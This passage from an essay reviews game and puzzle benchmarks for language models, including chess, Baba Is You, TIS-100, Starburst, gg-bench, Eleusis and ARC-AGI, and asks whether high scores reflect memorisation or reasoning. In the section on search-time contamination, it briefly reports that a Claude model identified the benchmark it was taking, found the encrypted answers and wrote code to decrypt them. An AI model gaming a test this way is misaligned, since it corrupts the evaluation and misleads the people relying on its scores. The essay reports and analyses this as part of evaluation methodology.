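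This result is hard to interpret because unfamiliar positions may simply be harder. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialised engine that learned by playing against itself, had an average loss that varied from 4 to 54 centipawns between the groups. Pleiss and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing each model's loss by that of a random player. This adjusts for how much a typical mistake worsens the position, but not for how hard the good move is to find. They accept that they can't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, and they had no human baseline.

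They put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. A person who knows the rules might need more time in an unfamiliar position but should not break them more often.

However, the side to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check, meaning their king is under attack, may only make a move that ends the attack, so most of the usual moves are illegal. Depending on the model, positions with a check account for 57–97% of all illegal moves in the unfamiliar group. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning played an illegal move in about 22% of the unfamiliar positions with a check, but in under 1% of those without. This looks much more like a specific weakness in noticing or answering checks than a general failure to apply the rules on strange boards. The evidence for a general failure is stronger for models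 without reasoning mode. Among positions with no check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 33% in the near group to 52% in the unfamiliar one.

The limit on answer length and the text notation may also have lowered scores. The researchers limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and in 40% of the unfamiliar positions it hit the limit because it began to reason in writing, against the instructions. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves in that group from 72% to 54%. A random board also produces an unusual line of characters that may break into awkward tokens, much as respelled words do in the linguistics problems. A fair human comparison would probably have to give people the same line of text and no board.

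Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each additional 1,000 tokens helped less in less familiar positions. GPT-5's loss fell by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in familiar positions, 7.2% in near ones and 3.8% in unfamiliar ones. But these figures are the total improvement divided by the tokens used. The total improvements were 77%, 85% and 65%, so reasoning helped most in the near group, whose positions the model was very unlikely to have seen. The benefit per token drops mostly because GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on an unfamiliar one. People also think longer about positions they don't recognise. The near group's results seem more informative, because with moderate reasoning GPT-5 played 500 legal moves out of 500 in positions that aren't in the database, which plain recall of published moves can't explain.

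### New puzzles from simulated games

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) also uses new positions, but they look more like real chess. A program plays six random moves for each side, and then Stockfish, set to a randomly chosen strength, plays out the game. Stockfish then searches the game at full strength for positions where exactly one move is best and the weaker player missed it. The program throws out puzzles whose answer is an obvious capture. This process yields about one puzzle for every five simulated games, and the test has 100 puzzles. A model can write up to a million tokens before it submits a move, and it gets credit only for the best move.

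When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. Five chess players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75% right, and the others, including one rated 2265, scored between 40% and 50%. Each player tried so few puzzles that these scores have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. The players' sample was also harder than the full set of 100, and models score 5.4 points lower on it. Comparing people's scores with models' scores on the full set therefore makes people look slightly worse than they are.

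Generality Labs, an outside group, audited the test in October 2026 and approved it, but found that several configurations of Claude often used up their tokens without submitting a move. Such failures are weak evidence of how well a model plays chess. In the version Epoch released that month, the harness prompts a model that was cut off to continue, and prompts it for an immediate answer if the whole budget runs out. Epoch reran every model it could, and the scores were broadly similar to the old ones.

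A model can't recall the answer to a position that didn't exist when it was trained, but it can still apply methods that chess books teach, such as looking for checks and forks. Epoch has also published the program that generates the puzzles, so anyone can produce more, and a company could train a model on them without using the 100 in the test. That would be the milder kind of contamination Nwadike and colleagues describe.

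### Keeping the game secret

Epoch AI responded to this problem by no longer naming the game. *Mystery Game Puzzles*, published in July 2026, has 100 positions from "a puzzle-oriented variant of a well-known game". It works much like the chess test. A program plays random games up to the middle, keeps positions with a single best move, and gives them to the model as text. Epoch doesn't publish the prompt, example positions or transcripts, to make it harder for companies to prepare for the test.

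Secrecy protects against targeted training better than new chess positions do. It gives less protection against a model using known methods, since the game is well known and the model has probably read about its strategy. To test a commercial model, Epoch also normally has to send the positions to the company that runs it, so secrecy partly depends on that company not looking at them.

Secrecy protects the test, but it also means readers have to trust Epoch. They can't check whether each puzzle has one best move, whether the prompt explains the variant clearly, or how far the variant departs from the ordinary game. They can't try the puzzles to judge the difficulty. If a model scores badly, they can't tell whether it planned poorly, misread the board or misunderstood a rule. Epoch marks an illegal move as wrong and an answer with no usable move as unanswered, but without transcripts outsiders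 can't tell why either happened. The auditors of the chess test found that Claude was running out of tokens. A similar fault in the secret test could go unnoticed unless Epoch found it or let an auditor in.

### Looking for remembered solutions in Baba Is You

Baba Is You is a puzzle game in which the rules are blocks on the board. While the blocks WALL, IS and STOP stand in a row, walls are solid. If the player pushes one of the blocks out of line, the rule disappears and the player can walk through walls. In an early level, a wall surrounds the player's character, Baba. After breaking WALL IS STOP, the player can either form FLAG IS WIN and reach the flag, or form WALL IS WIN and touch a wall.

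Baba Is You is seven years old, and its solutions are widely available online as text and pictures. Migdał and Grabowski (2026), in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, nevertheless used the original levels in a July test. They extracted the levels and the game's code, and gave models a text version with commands to move, undo and restart. The prompt named neither the game nor the level.

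Migdał and Grabowski then used Claude Fable 5 to search the records of all 522 winning runs for remembered levels or solutions. Models often recognised the game from the board alone, but a model recalled a walkthrough in only one of these runs. The walkthrough was for a different level and didn't fit the board, and the model then won by ordinary search.

Other attempts at recall went wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash, stuck on a level called Jelly Throne, misidentified it as "Prison", applied the solution to that level and failed. General knowledge of the game was more useful. The same model recalled that a player wins at once if an object is both YOU and WIN, which is a rule of the game rather than the solution to a level. The models could also have downloaded a walkthrough, since the testers had left network access open, but none tried, apparently because they assumed they were offline.

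Migdał (2026), in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, repeated the test in August with newer models and again found no sign that they knew the solutions in advance. Quesma, the company that published all these tests, had reported the same after a smaller rerun in late July. Scores rose quickly over the summer. Each model had three attempts at each of the eight introductory levels. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 88% of its attempts and Gemini 3.7 Flash in all of them, while the cost of the whole run fell from $124 to about $5. Grok's success rate rose from 75% to 96%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 29% to 75%. The next stage had 15 levels, with one attempt at each. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved six, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 14. GLM's new version scored the same as the old one on the introductory levels and solved one more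 level in the next stage. None of the models solved the bonus level Sunken Temple.

Some of the improvement may come from the harness. Migdał ran the new DeepSeek model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, while the July test of the introductory levels ran every model in a harness called Terminus-2. Migdał and Grabowski found that Terminus-2 discarded the model's reasoning between moves, so the model had to think through the puzzle again each turn. They fixed this for the later levels.

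How much the search's failure to find recall proves depends on what share of cases it would have caught, which nobody has measured. It could miss some, because a model can use a remembered solution without writing that it remembers it. If the search catches every case, finding none in 522 independent wins means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of wins came from recall. If it catches one in ten, the limit rises to about 6%, and if it catches one in a hundred, to 57%. The testers could measure the catch rate by secretly giving a model the solutions to some levels, telling it not to mention them, and checking how many of those runs the search flags.

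The runs themselves offer some independent evidence that the models weren't simply recalling solutions. Gemini 3.7 Flash spent two hours and 47 minutes on a level called Two Doors, and Claude Opus 5 spent an hour and a half on Crab Storage. A model that remembered the moves would not have needed so long, though this argument doesn't apply to levels that a model solved in two minutes. The solutions were also online well before 2025, yet Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the first level that year. Newer models might remember the same web pages better, but if so it is odd that the ones in this test kept recalling them wrongly.

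So recall of complete solutions probably explains few of the wins. Mirrored boards, or levels by players who never published a solution, would test this more directly. The search can't show whether a model reasoned or used known methods, including general tricks such as breaking a rule that blocks the way.

For comparison, Migdał and Grabowski timed a recording of a Twitch streamer who played the game live on its release day. He was about four times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and solved Sunken Temple too. He is only one person, and he had the advantage of playing the levels in order and learning from each, while the models started every level from scratch.

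### Beating the published solutions of TIS-100

TIS-100 is a programming game set on an imaginary computer with twelve small processors, called nodes. Each node holds at most 15 lines of code, and to exchange a value with a neighbour it has to wait until the neighbour is ready. Even multiplying two numbers takes some work. The game scores a working program on the number of cycles it takes to run, the nodes it uses and the instructions it contains, with lower being better for all three. Players have competed on a public leaderboard for a decade.

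Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), published in November, gave 16 models the game and its manual but not the leaderboard. The models attempted all 47 puzzles in the game and eight from community tournaments. Each model had one scored attempt per puzzle and 10 to 45 minutes to find a working program and keep improving it.

Making a program faster often makes it longer, so a puzzle usually has a frontier of trade-offs rather than a single best solution. A program counts as a new point on that frontier if no program on the leaderboard equals or beats it on all three scores: cycles, nodes and instructions. Suppose the leaderboard has one program with 100 cycles, 6 nodes and 40 instructions, and another with 160 cycles, 4 nodes and 25 instructions. A program with 120 cycles, 5 nodes and 32 instructions would be a new point, since the first uses more nodes and instructions and the second takes more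 cycles.

Wincon compared the results with the leaderboard of 15 October 2026 and accepted a program only if it also passed 100,000 tests. The models found 133 new points on 18 of the 55 puzzles, and three of these points were outright records for the fewest cycles. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved every puzzle and each found new points on 11 of them. Opus found 72 points and Astra found 32. Five of the 16 models found none. Solving puzzles and improving on the leaderboard seem to be partly separate skills, since Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 53 puzzles but found new points on one, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 52 and found new points on five.

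A program copied from the leaderboard can at best tie, and ties don't count, so none of the 133 programs can be copies of anything there. This is much stronger evidence against plain recall than finding no sign of recall in transcripts, because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its thinking or on access to its training data. A better program could have been online somewhere else, such as in a forum post, but players had strong reasons to submit their best work to the leaderboard, so this probably explains at most a few of the 133.

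The argument covers only the programs that beat the leaderboard. On the other 37 puzzles, a correct solution could still be a remembered one, though there is some indirect evidence against this. Wincon also scored how close each model came to the community's records, with 100 for matching them, and the two leading models got 77 and 78. If they had memorised the record programs and could reproduce them, they should have come closer.

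It is unclear how the models found the new points. A model might recall a published program and then remove an instruction, making it a few cycles slower, which could be enough for a new point in a part of the frontier that players had neglected. Players improved on most of the models' programs within days of publication, so there was evidently room for improvement. A cycle record is harder to explain this way, since it has to be faster than every program on the leaderboard, but the trick behind it could still be a standard one from another puzzle. The models were also told to keep improving their programs, and changing a program, measuring it and keeping whatever helps is itself a known method. Comparing each new program with the most similar one on the leaderboard would show which are small adaptations.

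In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes how AI agents under Healey's direction spent 14 days writing a program that searches for solutions. The program solved 24 levels that no program had solved before. Much of this result clearly came from search, which is a known kind of method. The agents designed the search program, but they didn't recall the solutions or work them out move by move. Judging how original their design was requires knowledge of the earlier solvers.

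### Answers found on the web during a test

A model with web access may find published answers during the test rather than recall them from its weights. Researchers call this search-time contamination, and it can affect any test whose questions and answers are online, however new the model is.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied search agents on three widely used tests of knowledge and reasoning: Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the average over a whole test by less than half a percentage point.

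The problem can be much more common when a test has been copied widely. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical tests, mostly using Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches can all be inspected. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that point to a copy of the test, pages that contain the question without the answer, and pages that contain both.

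The agent found pages with both the question and its answer for about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent test, and for 24% of those in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams that many websites reproduce. On MedMCQA, 19% of the agent's tentative answers were correct at the step where it found the page, and 79% one step later. It eventually got about 95% of those questions right. Sometimes the website listed the options in a different order, so the agent first copied the wrong letter and later corrected itself. Finding a page with only the question did not consistently help.

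The leaks' effect on the overall scores is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues estimate that they inflated scores by up to 4%. This matches the results on their 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions whose search results showed no trace of a test. However, those questions may differ in difficulty from the rest. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added at most about two points.

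The effect may have been larger on MedMCQA, where web search raised the agent's score from 72% to 87%. If the agent would have got 72% of the leaked questions right without finding the answers online, the leaked answers account for about five of those 15 points. The rest could come from legitimate research, such as looking up medical facts.

An agent may also find answers to questions it could have answered without them. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it. The number of leaked answers can therefore greatly overstate their effect on the score.

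The cleanest way to measure that effect is to block the leaked pages and run the same questions again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The model had found 11 answers in leaked material. With the leaks blocked, it still got eight of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. However, blocking also has to account for new ways that agents find leaked answers. The Decoder reports that in one case Claude identified the test it was taking, found the encrypted answers and wrote a program to decrypt them.

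Even without web access, a model can answer from memory instead of reasoning. The Decoder reports on a 2026 study by Fan and colleagues that gave models questions from web-search tests without any search tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions from memory, and Kimi K2.6 answered 62% of those in a Chinese version. Much of what looks like search skill may therefore be recall. The researchers try to prevent this in their own test, LiveBrowseComp, by asking about recent information and continually updating the material.

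## Starburst, a puzzle game made by one person

According to Chapin Lenthall-Cleary's *Starburst* (2026), the game began in the summer of 2024 as an intelligence test for people. The player receives observations of the sky in a simple fictional universe and has to work out that universe's laws. From time to time the player gets better instruments, which begin a new "era" and make the game easier, so solving it earlier earns a better score.

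Before era 10, the observations are mainly lists of slopes, which give the direction of each sighting above the horizon. The lists leave out some objects and don't identify the others. Suppose the slopes are 0.4 and 1.1 on one turn and 0.5 and 1.0 on the next. Two objects may have moved slightly closer together, they may have swapped places, or one may have dropped off the list while a third appeared. From era 10 on, the player has a full map and a catalogue in which every object keeps the same identifier, so the player can tell which object is which.

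The game originally had 13 eras. In late 2024, Lenthall-Cleary and a friend, Cole Gaboriault, tested the leading language models on it, and none could solve even the last and easiest era. Lenthall-Cleary then added seven easier eras, the last of which, era 20, should be trivial for almost anyone.

### The scores up to spring 2026

| Earliest era solved | Player |
|---|---|
| 18 | GPT-3.5 |
| 17 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
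| 16 | o1 (occasionally) and o3-mini (more reliably) |
| 15 or earlier | Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025 |
| 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in spring 2026 |
| 6 | Cole Gaboriault |
| 5 | Ethan, another friend |

Anthropic's models stayed at era 16 for most of 2025, until Claude Opus 4.5 got past it in November. Most of the scores are for models available for about $20 a month. In spring 2026 Lenthall-Cleary also tried Gemini Deep Think, which costs more, but it did not come close to solving era 9.

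Lenthall-Cleary doesn't give the number of attempts behind each score. The score is the earliest era a model can solve, so more attempts can only improve it. A model that solves era 15 one time in ten has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts, and an 88% chance in twenty.

As of October 2026, Lenthall-Cleary had posted no newer account of the game, and the comments under the spring post contained no later scores. The published scores are probably out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels in a large set of invented games. Claude Opus 5 solved another private test in the summer, according to James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*. James had built a ten-room dungeon in which the player must find three keys and work out a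 rotating room.

### A threshold fixed in advance

When the first models did badly, Lenthall-Cleary concluded that they couldn't reason and that their few successes came from knowledge. In era 17, the universe behaves in a simple way that the training data presumably describe at length, so a model might match the observations to something it had read. In era 15 and earlier, the player has to find a proper law of interaction. Lenthall-Cleary thought this law was almost certainly absent from the training data and that finding it would take some basic but new geometric reasoning.

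Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault then agreed that a solution in era 15 would change their minds, and they called the boundary between eras 15 and 16 the reasoning threshold. In February 2025, Lenthall-Cleary predicted "with low confidence" that OpenAI's o3 and its contemporaries would fail to cross it. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed it less than two months later, and Lenthall-Cleary admitted being wrong.

I think they deserve credit for keeping to their earlier agreement. A puzzle tends to look easier once a machine has solved it, and without the agreement they could have decided in April that the real test was era 14. Larger projects don't always keep to their plans so strictly. The Princeton riddle researchers, for example, changed their registered grading rule, though for a good reason.

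But a threshold fixed in advance can still be in the wrong place. This one lies just beyond the best score at the time, among the seven eras that Lenthall-Cleary added after models had failed the original game. Anyone who believes that models can't reason will tend to attribute whatever models have already solved to knowledge, and to draw the line right after it. The choice does have a basis in the game, because the law of interaction first comes into play at era 15, but it's less clear that knowledge also stops being enough there.

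The two friends set another threshold at era 9. If a model reached it, they would consider buying land in the woods as a refuge from an AI disaster. They chose this threshold, which still stands, when they expected intelligence to be the hardest thing for AI developers to achieve. Lenthall-Cleary now thinks that models have reached average human intelligence but still lack long-term memory and the ability to carry out long plans. A model might therefore reach era 9 without being able to do most remote jobs, and Lenthall-Cleary is unsure whether such a model would be dangerous.

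### Whether the law is new to the models

The claim that the law is absent from the training data rests on Lenthall-Cleary's own judgment. Readers can't easily check it because the public account leaves out the law, but Lenthall-Cleary offers to send the missing details to anyone who asks.

Even someone who knew the law would have trouble checking whether it was in a model's training data. The leading companies keep their training data secret, and a search of a public collection finds only the wording or formula that the searcher thought of. The law could also appear as an exercise in different notation, a paragraph about an imaginary world, or a few lines of code in a video game.

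Experiments on the models would probably reveal more than a search. A tester could describe the universe without giving any observations and ask a model for the twenty most likely laws. If the right one is usually on the list, the model can solve the game by testing familiar laws against the data. Khouja and colleagues used a similar control when they removed the information needed to solve their language puzzles. The tester could also change only the law and generate new observations. A model that relies on a remembered law should keep proposing the old one, while a model that works from the observations should find the new law about as often as the old one, provided the two are equally hard to infer.

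A model can also find a new law by a known method. Textbooks and histories of science describe how people have found laws from observations by tabulating positions, working out how the motion changes, and trying simple formulas until one fits. A model that does the same has not recalled the law, but it may not have needed a new kind of reasoning. So if Lenthall-Cleary is right about the training data, a solution in era 15 is evidence that the model didn't recall the law, but it doesn't rule out a known method.

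The argument that eras 16 and later need only knowledge also has a gap. A model may have read about the behaviour in era 17 many times, but the prompt doesn't name it. The model still has to connect the observations with the right piece of knowledge, which may take some reasoning. GPT-3.5 had presumably also read about simple motion, yet it couldn't solve the game before era 18. The boundary probably marks an increase in the reasoning required rather than the point where reasoning begins.

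### The leak and the edited post

The first version of the account, published in 2026, included part of the solution. A commenter called abstractapplic, who also designs games of inference, objected that models could now find these details by searching the web or learn them in training. Lenthall-Cleary removed them "out of an abundance of caution" but doubted that they had caused any contamination.

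One reason was that models had not done anomalously worse on similar games that were certainly not in their training data. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is rough. The other games differ from Starburst in length and difficulty, so a modest advantage from contamination would be hard to see. Lenthall-Cleary also mentions evidence based on which parts of the law are easy for models, but shares the details only privately.

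The leak can't explain the scores in the post, because the models were tested before the post was published. It is a bigger problem for later models, because their training data may include the original version or a copy, and editing the post doesn't remove those.

The game could also have reached the training data through public release or testing. Lenthall-Cleary describes it as publicly available since January 2025. In comments later that year in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, however, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault say they had not published it, partly for fear of contamination, and had only sent it to a few people who wanted to play. Even if the game was unpublished, every test of a commercial model sends the observations to the company that runs it, and some companies train on users' conversations. These conversations would be less useful to a later model than the leaked solution,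 because the attempts they contain may be wrong, but repeated tests could still make the game familiar.

### Length, procedure and the wall before era 10

Three human tests of Starburst took 12, 14 and 48 hours. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a low score could therefore reflect the length of the task rather than the difficulty of finding the law.

To check this, Lenthall-Cleary made two shorter games of the same kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro saturated the one that takes people about two hours, but no model, not even Gemini Deep Think, has saturated the four-hour one. METR estimates models' "time horizons", the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Some of the models that fell short on both games had time horizons of well over four hours. Lenthall-Cleary concludes that limited intelligence is holding the models back, probably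 along with other things.

The shorter games make length a less likely explanation, but the comparison with time horizons adds little. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% reliability is expected to fail half of all four-hour tasks. METR's tasks are also mostly about programming, which models are unusually good at. Lenthall-Cleary had made much the same criticism a year earlier, arguing that the measure combines a task's length with the specialised knowledge and problem-solving it needs. A long horizon in programming therefore doesn't show that a model can keep track of hours of astronomical data.

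Another companion game replaces physics with chemistry. The player mixes chemicals and watches the reactions, and the game takes roughly two to six hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on it but doesn't saturate it, so a general inability to choose experiments can't be the main obstacle. Lenthall-Cleary blames the difficulty of acting over long periods. Another game, about technology and engineering, might take 50 to 100 hours or more. After more than a year, nobody had completed it, and Lenthall-Cleary had not yet tried it on a model.

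Lenthall-Cleary has also changed the procedure for testing models on Starburst. At first, a model received the data for a single era and had to solve the game from that. It didn't have to decide when to stop collecting data, and it didn't see material from harder eras that might distract it. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, a model receives five turns of data at a time and chooses whether to ask for five more or propose a solution, much as a person does. Models at least as good as Opus 4.6 have done about as well under the new procedure as under the old one, or better.

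The new procedure makes it easier to compare models with people but harder to compare them with earlier models. "Comparable or better" means that part of the recent improvement may come from the change in procedure. The change would explain most of the progress from 16 to 10 only if the two procedures differed by several eras, which seems unlikely. A difference of one era is more plausible, and running the same five models under both procedures would measure it.

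The increases in difficulty between eras are also far from equal. Lenthall-Cleary admits designing much of the game in a hurry, and says the difficulty rises most steeply between eras 10 and 9, where the player loses the map and the catalogue. Models could improve a great deal and still stop at era 10, so a plateau there would be weak evidence of how fast they are improving. In spring 2026, Lenthall-Cleary expected models to stay stuck at era 10 for perhaps a year or two, but recalled what had happened to the previous prediction.

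Models may also fail in era 9 and era 15 for different reasons. In era 9, a model has to decide which of many unlabelled sightings belong together and keep an accurate record of them over many turns. The Tower of Hanoi results suggest that a model can fail at long bookkeeping of this kind even when it knows what to do. A tester could check whether matching the sightings is the obstacle by giving the model the slopes of era 9 with the identifiers of era 10. If the model then succeeds, it was.

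### From eras to human intelligence

Lenthall-Cleary equates a solution in era 10 with the ability of an "ordinary smart" or somewhat smart person. This is the weakest step in the argument, because hardly any data connect the eras with people's intelligence.

The account names three people who played, all friends of the author, and gives scores for two of them, eras 5 and 6. The models' scores run from era 18 to era 10. No reported human score falls in that range, so the claims that most people could solve era 15 and that an ordinary smart person would solve era 10 are estimates. Lenthall-Cleary's guess that the greatest geniuses would solve the game early in era 4 is also an extrapolation, to an earlier era than either friend's score.

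The two scores don't calibrate their own end of the scale either, because that would require an independent measure of how the players compare with other people. Lenthall-Cleary calls Gaboriault's play "highly intelligent" and Ethan's "inspired", but these are judgments of how they played this game. If the game is also supposed to measure their intelligence, the reasoning is circular.

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault admit to having "very little data" on Starburst, which they attribute to the 5 to 50 hours it takes to play. In their 2025 essay, they criticise other testers for reporting a single "human performance" figure, and argue that a test should come with the full distribution of people's scores. Where that is impractical, they ask for at least two people's or groups' scores from different points in the distribution, an honest estimate of where those points are, and similar conditions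 for people and models. They also want testers to report all the data they collect.

By these rules, Starburst has done reasonably well on conditions since its procedure changed. Two players in neighbouring eras barely meet the requirement for different points, and the account does not include the third player's result. A proper sample of a hundred people, at 25 hours each, would take 2,500 hours, and many would probably give up. The two-hour game would take only 200 hours, and testing even a few dozen people recruited in a known way would reveal more about the scale than any number of further tests on models.

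In place of such data, the two friends rely on intuition. They write, as a point in the game's favour, that models' results relative to people and to each other matched their intuitions. They reject IQ tests for models partly because a score of 136 for o3 seems absurd to them. Intuition is a reasonable place to start when designing a test, but if they trust the game because its scores agree with their impressions, those scores can't be independent evidence for those impressions.

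In *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, an article from the summer of 2025, Lenthall-Cleary converted Starburst scores "intuitively" into an intelligence rating from 1 to 5 and plotted it against METR's time horizons. OpenAI's models fell roughly on a straight line. Most of the Claude models fell on another, with longer time horizons for the same intelligence rating, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower than the older 3.5 Sonnet. Lenthall-Cleary wondered whether Anthropic was focusing on programming at the expense of general intelligence, or even holding intelligence down for safety, but called all of this speculative and said that 3.7 Sonnet's lower score could be noise.

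The straight line depends on the scale. An intuitive scale can put models in the right order, but the distances between its points are arbitrary. If someone changes their impression of a model and moves it from 3 to 3.5, the line is no longer straight. The idea about Anthropic didn't last long either, because within a year Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Starburst score of any model in its price range.

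Even if a large study found that people who solve Starburst early are generally more intelligent, the result might not carry over to models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, points out that validity concerns the inference from test items to the intended ability, not to more items of the same kind. In people, a good memory for detail, patience with data and skill at finding laws may tend to go together, so a test of all three can stand in for general intelligence. A model can have one of these without the others. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue that a test that measures intelligence and nothing else in people will work for models immediately. That may be true, but nobody has shown that Starburst is such a test, and a game with hours of record-keeping seems likely to measure other things too.

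### gg-bench: new games on demand

Starburst has one fictional universe, so a leak can spoil the whole test and any oddity in the design can affect every score. Both problems are smaller if a program can make new games on demand. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built this way, called gg-bench.

OpenAI's o1 wrote rulebooks for 1,000 two-player games and then wrote the code for each. A separate program learned every game by playing against itself, and the language model under test plays against that program. On each turn the model receives the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, so it can't easily lose by misunderstanding what is allowed.

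A generated game may be broken or impossible to win, and Verma and colleagues filtered out as many of these as they could. They discarded games whose code crashed and games that went on too long. To check that the opponent could be beaten, they saved the self-taught program at four stages of its training and had the versions play each other. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and the loser became the language models' opponent. This left only 126 games, in which the stronger versions won 91% of their matches on average, so a language model's losses can't be explained by an unbeatable opponent.

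The language models, all now old, each played 30 matches of every game, or 3,780 matches per model. GPT-4o won 9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10%. The reasoning models did much better: o3-mini won 31%, DeepSeek's R1 33% and o1 36%, with margins of error of five or six percentage points. The gap between the two groups is clearly real, but o1's lead over R1 could be due to chance or to o1 having written the games.

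Repeated matches and many games let readers tell which differences to take seriously, which they can't do with a Starburst score. Verma and colleagues also published the games and the code that makes them, so other people can look for faults, rerun the matches, or replace the games if they end up in training data. Writing the original thousand games with o1 cost $1,162. The researchers checked ten of the 126 games by hand and found that all ten followed their rulebooks. Ten is a small sample, and the result wouldn't be very surprising even if about a quarter of all the games were faulty, but other people can check more.

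A newly generated game can still turn out to be a known one, however. In one game, Isolation, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Nobody may claim a square next to one already taken, and a player who can't move loses. Mathematicians have long studied this game as a version of Dawson's chess. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves on the other side. Books on games teach this strategy, so a model could win by a known method even if it had never seen these rules.

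Verma and colleagues measured originality mainly by comparing each game's code with the code of the others. This shows that the 126 games o1 wrote aren't all the same, but not how many of them, or of the tricks that win them, were in the training data of the models that played.

### Eleusis: finding a hidden rule

Eleusis is closer to Starburst, because the player has to discover a hidden law. Robert Abbott invented this card game in the 1950s to imitate scientific discovery. One player makes up a secret rule about which cards may follow which, and the others try to guess it by playing cards and seeing which are accepted. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) turns the game into a test for one player.

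Louapre wrote 26 rules, from "only red cards" to rules in which the colour of the last card decides whether the next must be higher or lower. Twelve models played each rule three times, with a different deal each time but the same three deals for every model. A model has up to 30 turns. On each turn it plays a card, states its best theory and its confidence in it, and decides whether to make an official guess. The score is

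31 − number of turns − 2 × number of wrong guesses

A model that correctly guesses the rule on turn 10 gets 21 points. If it waits until turn 14 to confirm the rule first, it gets 17. It also gets 17 if it guesses correctly on turn 10 after two earlier mistakes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 17.0. GPT-5.2 found the rule in 95% of its rounds but averaged only about 15 points because, after finding the right theory, it waited an average of three and a half turns to guess. Louapre had recorded every model's theory on every turn, so he could recalculate the scores as if guessing carried no penalty. Opus would then have averaged 20.5, and GPT-5.2 would have gained more than four points.

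In Starburst's new procedure, a model also chooses between proposing a solution and asking for more data. A cautious model may find the law in one era but not propose it until the next. Its score then depends on both its ability to find the law and its willingness to answer. Lenthall-Cleary could separate the two by recording each model's current theory every five turns, as Louapre did.

The models' stated confidence would not be a good substitute. In Eleusis, a player loses one point by waiting a turn when their theory is right and two points by guessing wrong, so they should guess once the probability of being right exceeds two thirds. But when models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

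Louapre also graded answers more carefully. People can state one rule in many ways, and a wrong theory may make the same predictions as the right one. If the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, only red cards can ever be accepted, so "only red cards" is as good an answer as the real rule. Louapre therefore had a language model turn each guess into code and ran it alongside the true rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. A guess counted as correct if it always allowed the same cards as the true rule. A translation error could still make a grade wrong, but the method doesn't depend on one person's opinion of the wording. Starburst could use the same approach by running a proposed law forward from known positions and checking whether the objects end up where they should.

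None of this requires the rules to be new. "Only red cards" is a very familiar rule, and every model found it every time. Recall alone can't give the answer, because the model has to work out from the cards which of many familiar rules is in force. The harder rules combine equally familiar ideas, and the models found the hardest in only 8% of rounds. In Starburst, too, it may matter more that the law is hidden than that it is new. If so, the game could remain a useful test even if its law were in the training data, as long as the models didn't know that it was the answer.

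Louapre tried only one prompt and played each rule only three times per model. He also had no human baseline, which he calls a significant gap, so his results don't show whether 17 points would be a good score for a person.

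## ARC-AGI, and how the test setup changed the scores

In ARC-AGI, as in Eleusis, the player has to discover a hidden rule, but each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs the tests and a yearly competition. In 2026 the newest version led to a dispute about harnesses. One model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games.

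### Grid puzzles with a new rule each time

An ARC-AGI-1 task typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed outline with yellow. The player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Language models receive the colours as numbers.

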